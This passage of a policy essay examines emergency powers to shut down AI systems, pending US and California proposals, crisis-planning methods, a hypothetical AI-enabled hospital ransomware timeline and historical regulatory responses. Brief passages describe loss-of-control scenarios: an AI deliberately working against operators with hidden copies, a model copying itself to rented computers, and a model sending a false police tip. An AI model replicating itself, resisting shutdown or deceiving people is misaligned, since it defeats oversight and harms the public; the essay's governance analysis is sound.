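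A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. A system that only just meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for each day would be about 15 days' revenue. Roll Call's account of the bill includes no test for lifting an order. A company could presumably challenge an order in federal court, as it can most agency decisions, but that would take time it may not have. The bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January.

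On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations from a state agency advised by four outside experts. They include powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to develop its successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most incident reports would be due in 48 hours instead of 15 days. The shutdown power would apply only when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

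Refusal is a good trigger because officials can observe it. They would still have to decide whether the situation was an emergency. Legislators can write a test for that, along with an expiry date and a route to the courts, when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

The day after Newsom's announcement, three members of Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for companies' risk managers, argues that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence is enough. In March 2019, the FAA likewise had no written standard for grounding a fleet.

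A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, could determine how much of California's plan survives. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The version described in a summary published on 19 November would instead let states keep stricter rules.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in Reason magazine (2026). The ban would depend on what a system can do, whether or not anything had gone wrong, so it would not lapse when a crisis passed and officials could not tailor it to one incident. The magazine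 objects that products already in use have these traits. By the reasoning of the cable car example, a permanent ban also needs much stronger evidence than a temporary shutdown.

### Emergency powers without an emergency

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Cato Institute, 2026), Frazier warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened.

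June's export controls partly support this warning. Commerce acted on a research finding, not an attack, and the controls affected far more than the foreign users it had named. Emergency declarations also tend to last. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president can renew one every year, and Congress usually needs a veto-proof majority to end it. In 2022 the Cato Institute proposed that new declarations expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them.

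Supporters of the new powers reply that officials will need them before there is time to pass a law. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that slips out of control. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, the law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend emergency measures more generally, provided that the measures have clear end dates and courts actively review them.

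The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both want time limits, and Britain's seven-day rule is already stricter than what Cato proposed for the United States. Frazier's warning applies much less to requiring companies to build and test a shutdown mechanism, because officials would need a separate law before they could use it.

Officials without emergency powers would not necessarily show restraint either. In 2008 the Treasury stretched a law on exchange rates to guarantee money market funds, and in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on a chatbot. If Congress wrote a narrow power in advance, it could include an expiry date and require a judge's review, whereas officials who improvise set their own limits. But a frightened legislature may leave those limits out, and the outlines published so far cover how a shutdown starts in much more detail than how it ends.

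### Planning for an incident nobody has seen

Research on what to do after people lose control of an AI system is recent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) summarises several reports on the subject that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2025. One proposes a framework for emergency response that depends on organisations being ready and coordinating. Another examines ways to stop an AI system that has spread around the world: shutting down the internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, or using other AI systems against it. The first two would cut off hospitals, payments and food deliveries along with the AI, so governments have a strong reason to catch a problem while one company can still stop it.

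Gruetzemacher divides incidents by cause. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, as trading programs sometimes do, the remedy is an automatic circuit-breaker like the ones that halt trading on stock exchanges. If a system is deliberately working against its operators, officials need a planned series of increasingly strong measures, starting with closer monitoring and isolation. They should remove the threat before lifting any of these measures, because hidden copies of the system could start running again.

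The framework does not cover how to detect an incident or verify its cause. Detection was the hard part in 2026, when Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the police.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments should stop preparing for the most likely scenario and work out which capabilities would help across many. They point out that influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms. Britain's current risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, which excludes much of what people fear from AI.

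Their method has three steps:

1. Take four kinds of threat: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control, and seizures of power. For each, write eight scenarios that cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm.
2. List what a government might need to do, such as cutting off access to a model, and judge for each scenario whether it would apply, whether officials could do it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it would cause.
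3. Choose a rule, such as "helps in many scenarios and rarely backfires", and see which abilities satisfy it.

In a trial, coordination among government institutions and with other countries ranked highest under nearly every ranking rule. However, coordination by itself seldom settled a crisis. It was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a model already in use. Existing agencies could supply part of the response to cyber and biological attacks without special preparation, but much less of the response to loss of control of an AI system.

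These results are tentative. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. The ranking could easily change with a larger panel.

Governments have rehearsed very little for AI incidents. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran the first federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 experts from agencies and companies. After a second exercise, it published a playbook in January 2025 that sets out what companies should share and with whom. Sharing is voluntary, so the exercises improved contacts between government and companies without giving the government new powers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found clear gaps in incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border exercises. Fewer than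 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near-misses.

### An attack on hospitals, hour by hour

Suppose criminals abroad use a popular American AI model to break into hospitals, encrypt their files and demand payment. The model runs only on its developer's servers. The times below are invented, but the legal powers are real.

- Hour 0: Hospitals in Ohio, Bavaria and Yorkshire lose their patient records and turn ambulances away. Police can open an investigation, and the hospitals can disconnect their networks. Nobody suspects an AI model yet.
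- Hour 3: Investigators see that the malicious code is rewritten for each hospital within minutes. Only the developer's logs can show whether its model is responsible. The FBI can get a warrant for them, which takes time. US law also lets a company hand over records immediately if it believes that lives are in danger, but does not oblige it to.
- Hour 6: The developer finds the criminals' accounts and closes them. No American agency could have ordered this on its own authority.
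- Hour 9: The criminals return with new accounts. Officials now want the model to stop helping anyone break into networks, and in the United States they have to ask. The FBI can get a warrant to delete the malicious code from American computers, as it did in 2021 after a mass attack on Microsoft's email software. Commerce could repeat its export controls, but these might also take the model away from the people repairing the hospitals.
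- Hour 12: The European Commission could request a restriction without waiting for a hearing, and British ministers could make emergency regulations. Neither has done this before.
- Hour 24: The Bavarian hospitals must by now have sent an early warning to Germany's cybersecurity authority under EU law. California's 24-hour deadline probably never applied to the developer. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here criminals are directing it.
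- Hour 54: If the disruption is serious and irreversible, a developer that follows the EU's code of practice must by now have reported to the Commission. Its two days began at hour 6, when it learned of its model's involvement.

The law would allow officials to do quite a lot by hour 12, but mostly with crude tools. Suppose the attack has reached 8 hospitals by hour 9 and doubles every 12 hours. Without action, it will hit 24 more in the next day, causing €240 million of harm at €10 million per hospital. The table applies the rule s × p × H > C, where p is 1 because the attack is already happening. The figures for each measure are guesses.

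| Measure for one day | Share of the harm it prevents (s) | Harm prevented | Cost (C) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the criminals' accounts | 30% | €72 million | About €0 | €72 million |
| Stop the model helping anyone with hacking | 60% | €144 million | €20 million | €124 million |
| Switch the whole model off | 70% | €168 million | €200 million | −€32 million |

Switching the model off prevents only a little more harm than the narrower restriction, because the criminals can move to a model they have downloaded. A shutdown is the best choice only if the harm at stake exceeds €1.8 billion, as it might if the criminals attacked the power grid.

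An American agency can only request the best measure here, while the export controls come closest to the worst one. A willing developer would probably agree within the hour, so the gap in the law matters most if the company refuses or disputes the evidence. California's proposed power would cover that case. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown instead of a full shutdown, but only if lawyers accepted that criminals' misuse of a model counts as a loss of control. If lawyers argued over that for 12 hours, the attack would reach another eight hospitals.

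## Why some responses hit the target and others missed

In the hypothetical attack on hospitals, the outcome depended largely on what the law allowed. Legal power also mattered in the real cases, but it explains only some of the results below.

| Case | Timing | Fit | Exit | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 12 weeks late | Relied on pilots' reactions | Clear test, set slowly | 157 deaths in the second crash | Froze |
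| 737-9 MAX and MD-11, 2024–25 | 1 day and 4 days | Good | Inspection or repair | Lost flights | On target |
| Bank capital, 2007–08 | A year late | Loans to banks that needed capital | None needed | Part of a severe recession | Froze |
| Money fund guarantee, 2008 | Days | Good | Expired after a year | None, and it earned fees | On target |
| Short-selling ban, 2008 | Days | Poor | Lapsed in three weeks | Dearer trading, no known gain | Overreacted |
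| Silicon Valley Bank, 2022–23 | A year late, then 2 days | Guarantee suited the run | New lending ended after a year | About $16 billion | Froze, then on target |
| American virus tests, February 2020 | 19 days late | Blocked good laboratories | Deadline for evidence | Infections nobody counted | Froze |
| Antibody tests and hydroxychloroquine, 2020 | Fast | Let in too much | No deadline or study at first | Bad tests, a useless drug | Too loose |
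| British lockdown, March 2020 | At least a week late | Crude | No plan | Probably thousands of lives | Froze |
| Two-month vaccine rule, 2020 | 2 to 3 weeks' delay | Same rule for frail and healthy | Fixed length | Perhaps 10,000 lives | Too strict for nursing homes |
| Vaccine pauses, 2021 | Days | Too broad by age | Early review dates | At most about 160 American deaths | Near target |
| Fukushima before the tsunami | Never acted | No measure | No measure | The meltdowns | Froze |
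| Germany's reactors, 2011 | 3 days | Chose by age, a poor guide | Review set aside | Up to €8 billion a year | Overreacted |
| Japan's reactors after 2011 | Within 14 months | Treated all sites alike | No standard for two years | Trillions of yen a year | Overreacted |
| American reactors, 2011–12 | A year | Good | Fixed deadline for the work | $4 billion once | On target |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 10 days, after the repair | Far broader than the leak | Conditions within two weeks | At most a day's work per programmer | Overreacted mildly |
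| Cruise, 2023 | 11 days after the full video | Narrow | No date | Heavy for GM, light for passengers | On target |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | About two weeks | Missed Grok on X | Lifted for promises | Little | Near target |
| Grok in Britain and the EU, 2026 | No ruling after nine months | Inquiry only | No measure | Up to 270,000 images a day | Froze |
| AI agents in the United States, 2026 | 80 days to ask all developers for reports | Information only | No test | Incidents nobody reported | Froze |

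Eight of the 20 responses were freezes, four were overreactions, and six were on or near the target. In the other two, the FDA was deciding what to allow, and it was too strict once and too loose once. The counts are little evidence of how often regulators err, but the cases are useful for testing explanations of why they err. Six common explanations each account for some of the cases.

### A ready power and a reversible measure

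Officials should find it easier to respond well if the law already lets them stop a product and they can later reverse that decision. The vaccine pauses fit this pattern. Regulators needed no new law, and they needed little proof to justify a pause of a few days.

The FAA had the same advantages in March 2019 but waited for flight data. The European Commission had the power to order interim measures against Grok but opened an investigation instead. The US Treasury lacked clear power over money market funds in 2008, but its improvised guarantee worked.

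Having a power ready therefore helps, but somebody also has to be responsible for using it. The European vaccine regulator had a standing committee and set a date for its decision. The FAA had no written standard for grounding a fleet. Germany's three-month halt was formally reversible, but before it ended, the government decided to close the reactors permanently.

### Data held by the regulated company

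Boeing, TEPCO and the AI developers of 2026 all had evidence of danger that their regulators lacked, and the regulators froze in all three cases. This is to be expected, because a company has more reason to pass on reassuring results than alarming ones, so an agency that relies on it for information will usually underestimate p.

Silicon Valley Bank is a counterexample, because its supervisors knew of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to act on them. The FDA's ignorance about virus testing in February 2020 also had little to do with companies, because the CDC had the missing facts.

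Cruise also withheld information, but California responded well because it could punish the concealment itself. This explanation is probably the most useful of the six, because it predicts whether regulators will underreact or overreact, and legislators can act on it by requiring companies to report and punishing them for hiding information.

### Blame for the errors people can see

The people harmed when a regulator approves a dangerous drug can be identified, but those who die when it delays a good one are known only as a statistic, and few of their families blame the regulator. An official who fears blame will therefore be too strict about new products. This account fits both the two-month vaccine rule and the rule that kept American hospitals from using their own virus tests.

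The FAA's response to the 737 MAX is much harder to explain this way. Few errors are more visible than a second crash of the same model, so fear of blame should have pushed the FAA towards grounding it. A needless grounding would have been visible too, but if fear of blame can explain either decision, it can't predict which one a regulator will make.

Maor applies a similar logic to politicians, arguing that they overreact on purpose mainly when they are vulnerable to voters, in areas where they can easily claim credit. Merkel's halt, less than two weeks before a state election, is the closest match in the table, although her motive remains disputed.

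The theory explains freezes less well, because unelected officials were responsible for six of the eight. Maor also argues that deliberate overreaction sometimes works. A short-selling ban might have been worth some increase in trading costs if it had calmed the banks' lenders, but nobody has shown that it did.

### An old aim waiting for a crisis

Governments can attend to only a few problems at a time. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) based their theory of punctuated equilibrium on this limit. Officials ignore most signals for long periods and then respond abruptly to one, so policy barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once.

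The theory is about patterns across many decisions, so Jones and Baumgartner test it on whole distributions of choices. If governments responded in proportion to a steady stream of varied signals, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a bell curve. American federal budgets contain too many tiny changes and too many very large ones to fit that curve. The theory helps explain how one government can neglect a hazard and then overreact to it, but it cannot predict which crisis will trigger the overreaction or what officials will do.

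The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a crisis briefly opens a "window" in which people can push through a solution they already had, provided the political mood is favourable. Germany's nuclear exit fits this account well, since it revived the phase-out of 2002.

The vaccine pauses do not fit this pattern, because no party had been waiting for a chance to suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine. The AI Kill Switch Act is a different kind of exception, because it stalled in committee even though its sponsors had a crisis, a ready bill and an alarmed public.

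A government's earlier aims predict which measure it will choose better than they predict whether that measure will suit the hazard. In 2008, Treasury officials had a plan ready to buy mortgage bonds, but they dropped it within two weeks of getting the money. Romano complains, however, that legislators writing crisis laws often keep the ready-made plan.

### Other countries moving first

Regulators watch each other, and a ban abroad makes inaction at home harder to defend. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief about a danger can reinforce itself in this way. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, so each person who repeats the belief makes it more plausible to the next. Some repeat it because they assume others know more (an informational cascade), and some because they want approval or fear criticism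 (a reputational cascade).

Kuran and Sunstein wrote about citizens and activists, but their reasoning also applies to governments. Suppose each country's own evidence about a vaccine is right 70 per cent of the time, and people start out thinking the vaccine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Two countries suspend it, each because its own evidence points to danger. A third country's evidence points to safety, but combined with the evidence from the other two, it still leaves a 70 per cent chance that the vaccine is dangerous, so the third country suspends it too.

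Every later country reasons the same way, so 17 suspensions may rest on the evidence of two countries. If the vaccine is safe, the first two countries will both be wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Europe's suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine looks like a cascade, though probably one driven more by reputation than by information, because the European Medicines Agency had pooled the data and advised countries to continue. The SEC also banned short selling within hours of the British regulator doing so.

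Regulators do not always copy one another. The FAA held out for three days while other countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, no other EU country followed Italy in blocking ChatGPT, and the United States kept its reactors running after Germany shut down seven. Copying can also spread good decisions, since the countries that grounded the MAX were right.

Kuran and Sunstein recommend shielding civil servants from public pressure and relying more on expert review and cost-benefit analysis. They chose their main examples from scares that had led to costly rules. One was the explosion of TWA Flight 800 off New York in 1996, which many people blamed on a bomb. The government tightened airport security, and investigators later traced the explosion to a fuel tank.

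Shielding agencies is a sensible remedy for scares. But freezes outnumber overreactions two to one in the table, and shielding would have done little to prevent them, since the Fed was already among the best-shielded agencies in the world.

### A powerful industry pays for the stop

The supervisors' tolerance of bank dividends in 2008 and the White House's turn from threats to leniency in 2026 both fit the suspicion that regulators go easy on powerful industries. Germany's nuclear exit does not, because its Parliament voted by a large majority to take years of production away from some of the country's largest companies.

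Aizenman (2009), in *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation*, shows that rules can loosen without any lobbying. In the model, nobody knows how likely a financial crisis is, and people revise their estimate each year. To use invented numbers, people who thought the yearly chance was equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent would start with an average estimate of 5.5 per cent. After 20 years without a crisis, the standard rule for revising probabilities would lower that estimate to 2.2 per cent. A crisis the next year would raise it to 6.4 per cent.

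As the public's estimate of the danger falls, so does support for costly rules, and that support can disappear even when some regulation would still be worthwhile. Good regulators make this worse because the public cannot see their work and takes the calm they produce as a sign that the danger was small. After a very costly crisis, Aizenman's model predicts too much regulation, because the people who would pay for strict rules have too little say in writing them. This would apply to the German power companies as well as the American banks, but the paper is theoretical and does not test the prediction on real cases.

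Whether customers have a substitute may matter as much as the industry's power. Cruise's passengers could use Waymo, and most Europeans who missed an AstraZeneca dose could eventually get another vaccine, but nobody could replace the whole banking system. The MAX is again an exception, since the FAA refused to ground the planes even though US airlines had few of them.

### Studies of past crises and the cases they leave out

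Any list of famous disasters overstates how often disasters change the rules. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*. The book compares oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its editors chose cases where new rules usually followed because they wanted to know how rules change after a crisis, and they found that this varies widely with the crisis and the country.

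Mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have changed little, while the American acid rain programme of 1990 seems to have been a large reform that needed no crisis. Some responses in *Policy Shock* only hid inaction, while others reorganised whole agencies, according to the book's summary. The book is therefore good evidence on the forms that reform can take, but poor evidence on what makes it likely.

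In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible for now because the United States and China both put national advantage first. They examine the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and the WannaCry cyberattack to find out what would let governments use a crisis to break the deadlock.

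In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. Some hospital trusts switched off their systems because central advice came too late. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. Britain later centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but few international rules followed.

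Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because the harm hit all the major economies, its cause was clear, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to move fast. COVID-19 met few of these conditions, since governments quarrelled over the virus's origin and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

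Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions. The researchers also picked the three partly because the responses differed, so anything present in 2008 and absent in 2020 can look like a cause. They judge a response largely by the rules and institutions it produced. That measure makes the financial crisis the model and COVID-19 the warning, even though supervisors were a year late on bank capital in the financial crisis and the 2021 vaccine reviews had some of the best exits in the table.

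The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, examines the narrower question of when "warning shots" have led to international agreements. A warning shot is an event that makes people take a larger danger seriously.

- The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released very little radiation and led to no treaty. American operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants, which became a model for a worldwide one after Chernobyl.
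- Chernobyl in 1986 led to two binding conventions within five months. Its fallout crossed borders, its source was plain, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft a text.
- Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. Governments agreed a treaty in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. By then the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes and had dropped its opposition.
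- COVID-19 led to a pandemic treaty that took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

The newsletter draws five conditions from these cases: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, aligned political interests and a solution ready to use. The cases were selected partly because their outcomes differed, which is better than studying only crises that led to reform. But they were also selected because people in AI governance often cite them, so obscure warnings that led nowhere are missing.

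There are more conditions than cases, so almost any explanation would fit, and the newsletter calls its result a rough map. A treaty is also weak evidence that governments dealt with the hazard. The two conventions adopted after Chernobyl oblige countries to report accidents and help each other, but neither requires them to make reactors safer.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a warning shot alone would slow AI development. In its model, developers race to build a very powerful system, and a disaster hurts all of them whoever causes it. A warning shot that makes the disaster look worse lowers the value of leading and of following by the same amount, so it does not change the choice between them. A developer that trusts itself more than its rival may even race harder.

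The model predicts that only outside measures such as legal liability will change the race. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to pause training after its own incidents counts somewhat against this, although the pause was voluntary.

### How AI differs from aircraft, banks and reactors

Three differences limit how far officials can apply the older cases to AI.

- Copies can spread. Authorities could ground every MAX, but no order reaches every copy of a model whose weights are public.
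- No American or European agency licenses general-purpose AI models before release. A licence tells a regulator who is operating what, and suspending it is a simple way to stop. China's registration rules come closest.
- Cause is hard to establish. Investigators can recover a flight recorder or trace fallout to a reactor. If an AI system disrupts a market or a power grid, the fault could lie with the model, the company that deployed it, an attacker or some interaction between them.

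The first difference will matter more as open models catch up with the most capable models, which now run only on their developers' servers.

Governments could remove the second by passing a law, but a licensing agency would also need staff and equipment to examine the models. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. They also cite an industry forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, which is more than €1 billion a day.

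The third difference could delay an emergency response most. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 forum post that favours an immediate halt to advances in general AI capabilities, describes a hypothetical pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help. The developer's logs might hold the only proof. But the developer may have kept only conversations that its safeguards flagged as dangerous, and the culprit could have split the work among several accounts and models. The developer might also prefer to hide what it found.

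Cyberattacks by AI agents should be easier to trace, because the agents' speed gives them away. In the Hugging Face case, investigators identified the models responsible. The older technologies were not always transparent either, as the dispute over COVID-19's origin and the banks' hidden losses in 2007 show.

Officials can prepare for an emergency without knowing its cause, which is one reason Mengesha and colleagues plan around abilities instead of likely scenarios. In their example, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. A government can ask today who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal power it would need to stop the model. They say existing databases of AI incidents help little with this, because the databases sort failures by cause and harm and leave out the remedy.
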